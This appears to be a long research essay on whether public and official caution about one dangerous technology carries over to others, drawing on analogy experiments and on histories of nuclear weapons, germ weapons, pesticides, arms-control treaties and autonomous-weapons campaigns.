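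On this account, it is reasonable to react to similar things in the same way when the cause is unknown. Shepard and Kannappan's theory also predicts that as people learn which other things are harmful, their reactions will match the real dangers more closely. People who generalise wrongly have therefore often failed to update their reactions after learning the cause. After a battery warehouse fire, for example, people might be right to avoid everything with a battery in it for a week. Once investigators report that the warehouse's inspector took bribes, people should worry less about batteries elsewhere and more about whatever else he inspected.

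### Noticing that a lesson applies

To carry a lesson from one technology to a very different one, people have to notice an underlying similarity that is not obvious. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested how often this happens. They gave students a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once.

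Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads to it, so he sends small groups down many roads and they arrive together. In one experiment the researchers told students that the story might help, and 76% found the solution to the medical puzzle, compared with only 8% of students who had read no story.

Far fewer students solved the puzzle when nobody pointed out the connection. In another experiment, students memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a memory test, and then tried the medical puzzle. With a hint that one of the stories might be useful, 11 of 12 students (92%) solved it. Without the hint, 3 of 15 did (20%), and Gick and Holyoak thought that probably only one of the three had noticed the analogy. Both groups remembered the story equally well, but most of the students without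 a hint did not think to use it.

These groups were tiny, and students did better when the general's story was the only one. 
In that condition, 43% solved the puzzle without a hint, and the total rose to 76% after one. According to Pedone (2001), in this experiment and later ones, typically about 10% of people solved the puzzle with no story, 30% with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% after the hint.

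Some psychologists objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is nothing like drawing on one's own experience. Gentner (2025) recounts in *Analogy* that people produced many more analogies when researchers asked them to write a persuasive argument, though they may have made some of these up on the spot instead of remembering them. Trench and Minervino (2015) avoided this problem by using popular films that their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They described a new situation with the same underlying structure as a film and asked participants for a persuasive comparison. The film was used by 70% of participants when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not.

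Gentner concludes that people rarely transfer an analogy unprompted unless the two cases have some surface similarity, but she notes that experts are better at recognising a shared structure in their own field. Surface similarity is a reasonable guide in ordinary life, because things that look alike often work alike. It is a poorer guide when two technologies look nothing alike but governments would mishandle both for the same reasons.

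Survivors of a nuclear war would not need reminding of it, unlike people who half-remember a story in a laboratory, but they might struggle to see that it had any bearing on AI. The large effect of a hint in the laboratory suggests that a few people could make that connection for everyone else by stating it publicly and often. How far caution spreads might therefore depend more on whether scientists or officials are already making the comparison when the war happens than on how frightened the public is.

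An analogy can also mislead. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students had to suggest their own ways to capture the fortress. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups down one road in succession, 10 later suggested spreading the doctor's rays over time, compared with 3 of the other 21 students. That would not work, because the rays would still damage healthy tissue as much as the tumour. The students may not have believed in the idea, since they had been asked to write down everything they thought of. Even a useful story reduced the number of other solutions students proposed to the medical puzzle. Those who had read about the successful attack proposed an average of 1.2, compared with 2.1 for students with no story. Survivors of a nuclear war might similarly copy a remedy that suits bombs, such as guarding a scarce material, and spend less time looking for one that suits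 software.

### Analogies in government

In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews and declassified documents to study how American officials decided to fight in Vietnam. He found that they relied mainly on three earlier events, although they had advisers and archives to consult. The first was the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia and then faced a larger war a year later. The second was the Korean War, in which American troops stopped the communist North from conquering the South. The third was the French defeat by Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, which was a reason to stay out of Vietnam.

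Khong argues that officials used these analogies to work out what kind of situation they faced, what was at stake and which options might succeed. He also argues that they often used them badly, because they tended to choose events that resembled the present one on the surface. At Munich and in Vietnam, a hostile dictatorship threatened a weaker neighbour. But North Vietnam, unlike Germany, was not a great power that could overrun a continent, and many of those fighting the South's government were southerners.

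Sceptics reply that leaders may first decide what to do and then look for a historical comparison. Comparing a crisis to Munich was an effective way to win support for a war from Americans who remembered Hitler, whether or not the comparison had persuaded the president.

Private papers are the best evidence that leaders reason from historical analogies and don't only use them to persuade others. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) recounts that President Lyndon Johnson, while deciding whether to send a large force to Vietnam, wrote in a note to himself, "To give in = another Munich". He had nobody to impress in that note. His old friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but Johnson sent the troops anyway.

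The details of the policy also count against the sceptics. Khong argues that Johnson increased the bombing of North Vietnam gradually and rejected heavier attacks because he remembered that China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border. If Johnson had wanted the comparison with Korea only as a slogan, he would have had no reason to let it limit his options.

This does not prove that Munich or Korea changed Johnson's mind. People justify decisions to themselves as well as to others, and someone who already leans towards war will find Munich more convincing than Dien Bien Phu. An analogy can also first shape a decision and then help persuade others to accept it.

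## What did Hiroshima do to caution about other technologies?

After August 1945, anyone who wanted to warn about a new technology could compare it to the atomic bombings, a more vivid example than Munich. American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki three days later, killing well over 100,000 people. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since, so the two bombings are the only direct evidence of how such an attack affects people's caution about other technologies.

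The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are an imperfect guide to a limited nuclear war, because only one country had the bomb and it suffered none of the damage. Many Americans also believed that the bomb had ended the war and saved their soldiers' lives. The officials who later made decisions about other dangerous technologies had therefore seen this one succeed as well as kill people.

### The hydrogen bomb

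The technology most similar to the atomic bomb was the hydrogen bomb, which scientists at first called the "Super". An atomic bomb explodes by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses that explosion to set off a second reaction in a form of hydrogen, and designers can make it more powerful by adding hydrogen. If Hiroshima made people more cautious about a technology the more it resembled the atomic bomb, caution about the hydrogen bomb should have risen sharply.

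The decision became urgent on 23 September 1949, when President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended against it. Its chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. All eight members at the meeting hoped the world could avoid the weapon. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop it, and warned that it "might become a weapon of genocide". The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge, and thought American instruments would probably detect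 a test by anyone who broke it.

Hiroshima does not seem to have been what made the builders of the atomic bomb cautious about the hydrogen bomb. Their report mentions neither Hiroshima nor Nagasaki, and the committee explained that its reasons were largely technical. It put the chance of producing a working weapon within five years at only "better than even". The six members of the majority also thought that their country would lose little by forgoing the hydrogen bomb, because it could retaliate against a Soviet one about as effectively with atomic bombs. The committee objected to a weapon too large for any military target, but it did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report it asked for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

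The five commissioners disagreed, and their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman all their views in a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Lilienthal and two others opposed the weapon. Hiroshima appears once in the memorandum, as a unit for measuring the Super's power. Lilienthal feared that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons and saw them as a "relatively cheap and easy solution" to the problem of defence. If he was right, the atomic bomb had made the public more confident in weapons of mass destruction. Gordon Dean, one of the two commissioners on the other side, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls, but he would not renounce the weapon first because that might give the Soviet Union a monopoly.

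Truman sided with Dean. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed forces, told Truman it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. By Bundy's account, Truman met for seven minutes on 31 January 1950 with the three officials he had asked for advice. He asked whether the Russians could do it. They nodded, and he replied, "we have no choice."

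Six weeks after his first order to work on the hydrogen bomb, President Truman ordered an all-out programme. By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to giving atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) says this influenced Truman's second order. Some supporters of the bomb disliked it as much as its opponents did. The chemist Harold Urey said in Time that he was "very unhappy" to conclude that the United States should build it, but he thought that losing the arms race would mean losing American liberties.

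The United States tested its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. The device released as much energy as 10 million tonnes of TNT, compared with about 13,000 tonnes for the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014). The Soviet Union tested its own less than a year later, and Bundy found no evidence that Soviet leaders had hesitated.

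Ordinary Americans had almost no chance to object because Truman kept the debate secret. When a senator mentioned the subject on television in November 1949, no newspaper followed it up for nearly three weeks. The decision is therefore evidence about officials and their advisers, but weak evidence of how widely the public feared the bomb.

Bundy thought that Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but that his advisers had left out a better one, an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs. Each country could detect the other's tests without entering its territory, and neither could be sure it had a weapon without testing it. Fermi and Rabi had nearly proposed such an agreement, but nobody asked them to develop the idea and they did not campaign for it. Bundy thought the cautious advisers lost partly because the only alternative offered required the United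 States to stop alone.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons and atomic bombs have little in common as engineering, but both can kill huge numbers of civilians. People began comparing them within months of Hiroshima. On 4 January 1946 a New Zealand newspaper, the Northern Advocate, summarized an American government report on wartime germ research in *Offensive-Defensive Study Of Disease Germs For Use In War*. Officials warned that small countries as well as large ones could develop such weapons. Unlike atomic bombs, germs needed no huge factories, and a government might disguise the work as medical research. The bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury gave a similar warning in Time's *Germs for World War III*.

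The warning could support either restraint or rearmament. If any country could make germ weapons, the world had a strong reason to outlaw them, but a country that gave them up alone would still be exposed to everyone else's. The United States kept its programme. According to the U.S. Army's history, it focused on research and planning from 1946 to 1949, expanded the programme during the Korean War from 1950 to 1953, and increased research and testing again from 1959 to 1962. American planners wanted the weapons mainly to deter other countries from using theirs. The Soviet Union also had a secret programme throughout these decades, but historians know less about its leaders' reasons because many records remain closed.

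Caution about biological weapons did not noticeably rise after the Soviet atomic test either. On 25 October 1949, four days before Oppenheimer's committee met, the U.S. Department of Defense asked Earl Stevenson to lead a full review of chemical warfare. On 7 November it extended the review to biological weapons and to radiological ones, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The review was starting just as Oppenheimer's committee was arguing that the hydrogen bomb was too terrible to build, though the timing may be a coincidence.

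The United States ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, 24 years after Hiroshima. A government review had concluded that the weapons had little military use and added nothing to deterrence, and that their spread to other countries would threaten Americans. *Evolution of Biological Warfare Policy, 1945-1990* attributes much of the pressure in Congress to concern about the storage, transport and open-air testing of chemical weapons. None of these reasons depends on horror at the atomic bomb. Nuclear weapons may have made the decision easier, because a country with thousands of them had little need for biological weapons to deter an enemy.

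### Nuclear power

Governments also promoted nuclear power in these years, and some used the horror of the bomb to argue for it. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear material for purposes such as medicine and electricity. He presented the plan as a way to put a frightening discovery to good use.

Japan is the strongest test of whether caution carried over, because no other population had more reason to fear anything nuclear. In early March 1954, politicians including Yasuhiro Nakasone, a future prime minister, won lower house approval for Japan's first budget for reactor research. They argued that the country had little fuel of its own and must not fall behind in a new source of energy.

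That same week, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, in fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion leaves behind. The boat did not reach port until the middle of the month, so the politicians did not know about the contamination when they voted for the budget.

By the time Japan's parliament next voted on nuclear energy, in December 1955, legislators knew that the crew of the fishing boat Lucky Dragon No. 5 had fallen ill from hydrogen bomb fallout and that its radio operator had died. They also knew that tens of millions of Japanese had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. They nevertheless passed the Atomic Energy Basic Law, which promoted nuclear energy but, out of caution about weapons, limited it to peaceful purposes.

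The distinction between bombs and reactors was reasonable, since a power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb and nobody was proposing to use one against a city. But a serious accident could release some of the same radioactive substances that had poisoned the fishermen, and parliament went ahead despite this similarity.

### Wiener and von Neumann

Some individuals took the lesson of Hiroshima further than their governments did. Norbert Wiener was an American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime paper that would help with work on guided missiles. Wiener (1947) refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made it clear that to provide scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He argued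 that the scientists who built the bomb had given unlimited power to the people they were least inclined to trust with it. He added that he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

Wiener's letter is good evidence that caution transferred, at least in one man. He wrote it less than two years after the bombing, gave the bombing as a reason, and accepted limits on his own career. He could have learned that missiles were dangerous from the German rockets that killed thousands of civilians during the war, but he wrote about the atomic bomb instead.

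His refusal had little practical effect. The government owned the paper, and Wiener acknowledged that the company could get it elsewhere. In *Pure Science*, published in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, James Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility".

Wiener's warning about automation in *Cybernetics* (1948), reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, also mentions Hiroshima, but it is weaker evidence of transfer. Wiener predicted that computers connected to sensors and motors would run factories without workers. He thought machines would devalue the human brain as they had already devalued human muscle, until the average person had nothing to sell that was worth buying. He wrote that the founders of cybernetics could only hand their science over to the existing world, which was "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima".

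But in the same passage Wiener wrote that he had seen the potential of automatic machines, for good and evil, "long before Nagasaki". By his own account, the bomb did not cause his concern about automation, though it may have made him more pessimistic about the people who would control the machines.

Wiener thought that suppressing work on computers would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers, so he did not ask for restrictions. He preferred to explain the work to the public and to keep his own research to subjects far from war, such as physiology. He also tried to warn the trade unions. One or two senior officials in the CIO, a federation of industrial unions, listened sympathetically but could do no more. He was still trying in August 1949, when he sent Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union, the letter now published as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's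 Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*.

John von Neumann, another mathematician and a pioneer of computing, was on the opposite side of the weapons debate. His MANIAC computer helped build the hydrogen bomb, and he later joined the Atomic Energy Commission. Yet in *Can we survive technology*, von Neumann (1955) worried about technology in general. He argued that for two centuries industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading them over more territory. Weapons and machines now affected areas as large as the Earth, so there was nowhere left to expand. Political units, he thought, were still too small and badly organised to cope.

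If von Neumann was right, every powerful technology was becoming more dangerous for the same reason, and people should have been more careful with all of them. But he did not get the idea from Hiroshima alone, or perhaps at all. He traced parts of the crisis back to 1914 and wrote that nuclear weapons "merely" brought a longer development to its climax. He was also confident that nuclear reactors would become much cheaper. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reprints his proposed safeguard, a long series of "small, correct decisions" made as problems arose.

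Neither man asked for a rule about computing, and neither appears to have changed one. The American government was paying for faster computers, partly to design better bombs. Wiener changed what he was willing to work on, but that did not become a norm for other engineers.

### From fallout to pesticides

Fear of radiation from fallout did eventually influence the law on a technology unrelated to nuclear weapons. The test that contaminated the *Lucky Dragon*, on 1 March 1954, was more than two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. The historian Mark Stoll writes in the Environment & Society Portal's *The Power of a Book* that radioactive fish from that boat and others went on sale in Japan, and that people ate some of them before anyone realised the danger.

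Americans soon found that fallout was in their food. In *The Fallout of Silent Spring*, a lecture on environmental history, William Cronon explains how radioactive strontium-90, which has a half-life of 28 years, moved from soil into grass, then into cows' milk, and then into children's bones. Researchers in St Louis found it in baby teeth, of which they collected hundreds of thousands. Public anxiety contributed to a pause in testing in 1958 and to a treaty in 1963 that moved most tests underground. This caution was about nuclear weapons themselves, so on its own it would not show that caution transferred to other technologies.

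In 1962 the biologist and nature writer Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, in which she argued that synthetic pesticides, including the insecticide DDT, were poisoning wildlife and people. It became a bestseller within weeks. Ralph Lutts's explanation in *Chemical fallout* (1985) was that Americans had already learned from nuclear fallout to fear an invisible poison that lasted for years and reached them through the environment. He argued that this helped Carson's readers understand the danger from pesticides more quickly.

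Carson encouraged readers to compare chemicals with radiation. Her book opens with an imaginary town where white powder has fallen from the sky and the birds have died. The first pollutant she names is strontium-90, and she describes the death of the *Lucky Dragon*'s radio operator. Michelle Mart's *Rhetoric and Response* (2010) quotes her as writing that "the parallel between chemicals and radiation is exact and inescapable". Carson argued that both could cause genetic mutations and cancer. Unlike the students to whom Gick and Holyoak gave no hint, her readers did not have to notice the similarity themselves, because she pointed it out several times.

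The atomic programme also contributed to the science in Carson's book. Cronon explains that ecologists used radioactive substances to trace how chemicals move from plants to the animals that eat them, and then to their predators. Carson relied on this research when she argued that DDT becomes more concentrated at each step. This knowledge did not depend on fear of the bomb, because scientists could have used the same tracers even if nobody had ever bombed a city.

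Regulation followed gradually, and Carson's supporters had to overcome opposition from chemical companies, which had spent heavily to discredit her. President John F. Kennedy's science advisers published a report on pesticides in May 1963, and newspapers named Carson in almost every account of it as the reason the advisers had taken up the subject. The advisers recommended more research and tighter control, and said the goal should be to stop using persistent toxic chemicals. In 1972 the new Environmental Protection Agency banned DDT in the United States, and a new federal pesticide act followed that year.

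The new caution had limits. Mart points out that American farms used twice as much pesticide in 1994 as in 1962. To avoid looking like cranks, Carson and her allies had presented the problem as misuse, which implied that the same chemicals could be used properly. The columnist Joseph Alsop scornfully compared the 1963 report to "an old lady's moral lecture to a confirmed drunk".

### Other explanations for the reaction to *Silent Spring*

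There were other scares in the period besides fallout. Thalidomide, which doctors in Europe and Canada had prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. In the summer of 1962 Americans learned that Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept the drug off the market in the United States. *The New Yorker* had begun printing extracts from *Silent Spring* in June, and the book came out in September.

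Thalidomide explains the public's reaction to *Silent Spring* at least as well as fallout does. It was a synthetic chemical that experts had declared safe, and it harmed children before they were born. Stoll thinks few events could have done more to make Carson's message convincing. Nobody can now separate its influence on her readers from that of strontium-90. It cannot explain why she wrote the book, because she signed the contract in 1958, before the drug's harm was known, or why she chose radiation as her main comparison. The scandal's most direct legal result was also in a different field, when Congress tightened the rules for approving medicines in October 1962.

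Pesticides had also caused alarm of their own. In 1957 the Department of Agriculture began spraying huge areas from the air to eradicate fire ants and gypsy moths, and large numbers of fish, birds and other wildlife died. Long Island residents went to court in 1958 to stop the spraying. Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, the government announced that some cranberries contained a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats, and many Americans refused to buy any. After these events, the public might have welcomed *Silent Spring* even if there had been no nuclear tests.

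It is unclear how much the public knew about the dangers of pesticides before *Silent Spring*. According to The New Atlantis' *Reading Rachel Carson*, a government study prompted by the book found that people had generally been unaware that pesticides were toxic until they read it. If so, a comparison with a danger they already knew would have been especially useful. But the cranberry boycott is hard to reconcile with such widespread ignorance.

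Lutts's argument cannot explain Carson's own caution, which began before the worry about fallout, but it does not depend on doing so. In 1945, after editing reports on DDT for the Fish and Wildlife Service, she offered *Reader's Digest* an article about its dangers. The magazine turned her down, but in 1959 it published someone else's article criticizing pesticides. Editors had evidently become more willing to print such warnings. Five years of worry about fallout could explain the change, as Lutts would expect, but so could two years of news that government spraying had killed birds and fish.

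Other historians date environmentalism much earlier. In *The Myth of Silent Spring*, Chad Montrie traces it to the nineteenth century, when workers, sportsmen's clubs and community groups protested against the effects of factories and growing cities. This is a serious objection to any claim that fear of the bomb created the environmental movement, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that fallout made the danger of undetectable contamination easier to grasp. Earlier protesters could see and smell the smoke and filthy rivers they complained about, but a mother in 1962 could not tell whether a glass of milk contained strontium-90 or DDT.

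Lutts's argument is therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't show that the United States would have kept DDT if there had been no fallout. Pesticides had already done visible harm, and officials could justify the 1972 ban by that harm alone. Fallout probably made the public receptive to warnings about pesticides sooner, and to a broader argument than one about dead birds.

If caution did carry over, similarity of harm seems to have mattered more than similarity of design. Both superpowers built the hydrogen bomb, although it was the atomic bomb's closest technical relative. Pesticides work nothing like a nuclear weapon, but they reached people by the same route as fallout and raised the same fear of cancer. A gradient effect could produce this result if people judged similarity by what a hazard might do to their families. Military rivalry could also explain the difference, because each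 superpower had to worry that the other would build the hydrogen bomb first, while another country's use of DDT on its own crops posed no threat to the United States.

The bombing of Hiroshima does not seem to have had the same effect by itself. The Food and Drug Administration approved DDT for public use in 1945, the year of the attack. In August 1946 *The New Yorker* devoted a whole issue to John Hersey's account of the survivors, including those who fell ill from radiation days after the blast. DDT sales still grew rapidly, and aircraft sprayed it over farms and suburbs for another decade. Americans began to worry widely about invisible poisons only after fallout from nuclear tests had contaminated the milk their children drank.

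## Have bans on one weapon been extended to weapons that had not yet caused a catastrophe?

The American ban on DDT is doubtful evidence that fear of fallout spread to pesticides, because DDT had already done harm. A treaty against a weapon that had not yet killed many people would be better evidence. Governments have debated extending a ban to such a weapon at least three times: from poison gas to biological weapons, from the atomic bomb to any equally destructive future weapon, and from landmines to weapons that choose their own targets.

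### From gas to germs

Between 1915 and 1918, armies on both sides of the First World War used poison gas, which killed roughly 90,000 people and injured around a million. Governments took almost seven more years to agree on a general ban. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how the former enemies kept their gas programmes after the war. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, a committee proposed legalising gas attacks on military targets and protecting only centres of civilian population. The United States blocked the proposal, and five powers instead signed a treaty against gas. The treaty never came into force because France objected to its rules on submarines.

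In May 1925 the League of Nations held a conference in Geneva on the arms trade. Theodore Burton, who led the American delegation, proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, the head of the Polish delegation, immediately asked the conference to add germ weapons to the ban.

The export ban soon failed. Many poisonous chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so nobody could say which shipments to stop. Countries without a chemical industry also feared that they would be unable to buy gas while their rivals kept making it. The delegates settled for a short protocol against using gas in war, and the first draft did not cover germ weapons.

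Sosnkowski objected on 8 June, citing gas as a precedent for germ weapons. Before the war, he said, chemical weapons had been "still in the field of theory", and no general or scientist had foreseen what they would do. He expected germs to be worse because they were cheap, a country could make them in secret, and an epidemic would reach civilians whether or not the attacker wanted it to. Burton replied that his instructions did not cover germ warfare, but he accepted the addition immediately and nobody opposed it. In the final text, the parties agree to "extend this prohibition" to bacteriological methods.

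This is close to the best evidence of transfer a historian could hope for, because Sosnkowski gave a recent catastrophe as his reason for banning a different weapon, which had not yet caused one, and the ban became law. But he had other reasons to worry about disease. Zanders reports that typhus killed more than 140,000 people in Poland between 1916 and 1923, and that the influenza pandemic killed another 200,000 to 300,000. Sosnkowski's ten-year-old daughter was among them, and he fell gravely ill himself a week after her death. Beckstead doubted that the 1918 pandemic had made anyone careful about nuclear weapons. It may have done more to make Sosnkowski fear germ weapons, although he never mentioned the pandemic in the negotiations.

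Poland also had a powerful neighbour, the Soviet Union, which had refused to attend. In 1924 Polish newspapers reported that Soviet laboratories were preparing bombs filled with cholera and plague. Zanders suggests that Poland may have made its proposal mainly because it feared falling behind such a neighbour. If so, it drew the comparison with gas partly to win over the other delegations.

### Why the promise was cheap

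The delegations needed little persuading to ban germ weapons, as none is known to have had a stock of germ bombs to protect. The scientists whom the League had consulted also thought of germ warfare as a problem for the future. *The Polish Paradox* (Petersen, 2025) cites one of them, the Danish professor Thorvald Madsen, who thought it had no real importance for the time being. German agents had used germs against farm and transport animals during the war, but only in small acts of sabotage.

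The protocol banned only the use of both kinds of weapon, so countries could still develop, make and store them. It bound each party only towards other parties, and many governments added reservations, which are formal statements that limit what a country has agreed to. These typically said that the promise would lapse if an enemy broke it, and some said it would also lapse if an enemy's ally did. The protocol therefore amounted to a promise not to strike first, and no inspectors checked what countries were storing. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024), a resolution again asking the remaining governments to withdraw their reservations. The vote was 181 in favour and none against, with two abstentions.

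Poland itself did not become noticeably more careful. According to Petersen, its military intelligence service was already describing germs for sabotage as an urgent need in April 1924, a year before Sosnkowski's speech. A League questionnaire about the danger of such weapons, meant to encourage restraint, had helped to interest the service in them and so to start a weapons programme.

During the Second World War the Polish resistance used germs against the German occupiers. Sosnkowski, by then commander-in-chief, reported in July 1944 that the resistance had posted 745 contaminated letters in one month. Petersen considers this a breach of the protocol, because Germany had not attacked Poland with biological weapons. His evidence is hard to reconcile with Zanders's statement that no party broke its promise on biological warfare. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, spread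 plague in Chinese cities.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1925 addition mattered more in the long run. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, making and storing germ weapons, and its preamble refers to the Geneva Protocol. Zanders argues that the protocol prepared the way for disarmament because governments found it harder to justify spending on weapons they had promised not to use first.

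The review *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) calls the protocol "only a qualified success" and lists other possible reasons why nobody has fought a large germ war, including deterrence and the difficulty of using germs as weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention does not require inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ programme after signing it.

The order in which governments gave up the two weapons also suggests that horror at the gas attacks was not the main influence. Gas had caused the catastrophe, yet governments did not sign a treaty against possessing it until 1993, 21 years after the one on germ weapons. Britain had proposed separate talks on germ weapons in 1968 because talks on both together were making no progress. Armies had large stocks of gas and expected to need them, whereas the United States had decided that its germ weapons had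 little military use.

The convention covers weapons that nobody had imagined in 1972, because its definition depends on purpose. It applies to any germ or toxin, whatever its origin, of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. A virus engineered next year is therefore already illegal as a weapon. The export ban had failed because the same chemical could be a weapon or an industrial product. When League committees returned to that problem after 1925, they worked out an early form of the convention's test.

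### Weapons that did not exist yet

Within six months of the bombing of Hiroshima, governments were already grouping other weapons with the atomic bomb. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for the elimination of atomic weapons and all other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". The UN General Assembly repeated the phrase in its first resolution, on 24 January 1946.

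In August 1948, a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, weapons made from radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with comparable destructive effects. The commission's job was to discuss conventional arms, and it needed a definition to identify the weapons it would leave to others. On paper, the definition extended caution to technologies that nobody had invented, but accepting it did not require anyone to give up anything.

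The Soviet Union tried to make the idea binding in 1975 by proposing a treaty against new types of weapons of mass destruction. Its diplomats later offered examples, such as weapons that would injure people with very low-frequency sound or electromagnetic radiation. Western governments replied that nobody could verify a ban on unspecified weapons. They preferred a separate treaty for each new weapon once someone had identified it.

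Both plans had a weakness. The Soviet plan required governments to judge whether a half-finished invention would one day be as destructive as an atomic bomb, and a laboratory could always deny that it would. The Western plan delayed negotiations until a weapon was advanced enough for others to recognise, and by then its owner would have something to lose by giving it up. The Biological Weapons Convention avoids much of this difficulty because an inspector can at least ask what a particular germ is for, whereas nobody can apply a test based on destructive effect until somebody has built the weapon.

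The proposal went to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that decides by consensus, and has stayed on the agenda since. The General Assembly periodically passes a resolution asking the Conference to keep the subject under review and to recommend talks on any particular weapon it identifies. No treaty on new types of weapons of mass destruction has resulted.

The Conference has not even banned radiological weapons, although the 1948 definition names them. The United States and the Soviet Union presented the main elements of a treaty in 1979, but the talks stalled, partly because some countries also wanted to prohibit attacks on nuclear power stations. In 2023, according to the United Nations, the General Assembly was still urging the Conference to begin negotiating a ban. Even a specific weapon of little value to armies can go unbanned if no government cares enough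 to overcome other governments' disagreements.

### From landmines to autonomous weapons

Landmines and cluster munitions harmed people gradually. A mine can kill a farmer decades after a war ends. A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, and some that fail to explode on landing can go off later, such as when a child picks one up. In 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, with the American activist Jody Williams as its coordinator.

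The campaigners first sought a ban on mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, and in 1996 they agreed only to tighten the limits on mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the convention, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after talks under the convention failed in 2006, and 94 states signed that treaty in December 2008. The United States, Russia and China did not join either treaty.

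Several of the same people then turned to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch helped set up the coalition Stop Killer Robots in 2012. Its first coordinator, Mary Wareham, had worked on the landmine campaign, and Williams was another founder. Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, who had helped lead the campaign against cluster munitions, started the organisation Article 36, which popularised the demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons.

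Autonomous weapons and landmines are more alike than they look. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so the operator may not know exactly whom it will strike, or when and where. Someone who lays a mine also doesn't know who will step on it or when, so a campaigner who had spent years on mines had good reason to see the resemblance.

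Some people feared autonomous weapons before the mine campaigners took up the issue. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey had been warning about them in public since 2007, and in 2009 he and other academics founded a committee to press for limits on armed robots. The earlier campaigns contributed experienced staff, contacts in friendly governments and a plan for what to do when consensus failed. The mine campaigners therefore passed on a method, but this is only weak evidence that the harm from mines made anyone more afraid of robots.

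The method has won votes. On 6 November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly backed further work towards rules on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) names the five that voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

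The vote was not binding, and the decision lay with the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who had been discussing the subject since 2014 and met in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed to start negotiating rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the effort fell short and that campaigners blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. On 21 November the conference agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

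Some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate on autonomous weapons outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The bans on mines and cluster munitions came about that way, but the approach may work less well for autonomous weapons. Many armies could manage without mines, and campaigners could show governments thousands of amputees. Autonomous weapons have few documented victims so far, and the countries developing them expect them to be very useful. A treaty without those countries would cover few of the weapons it was meant to stop.

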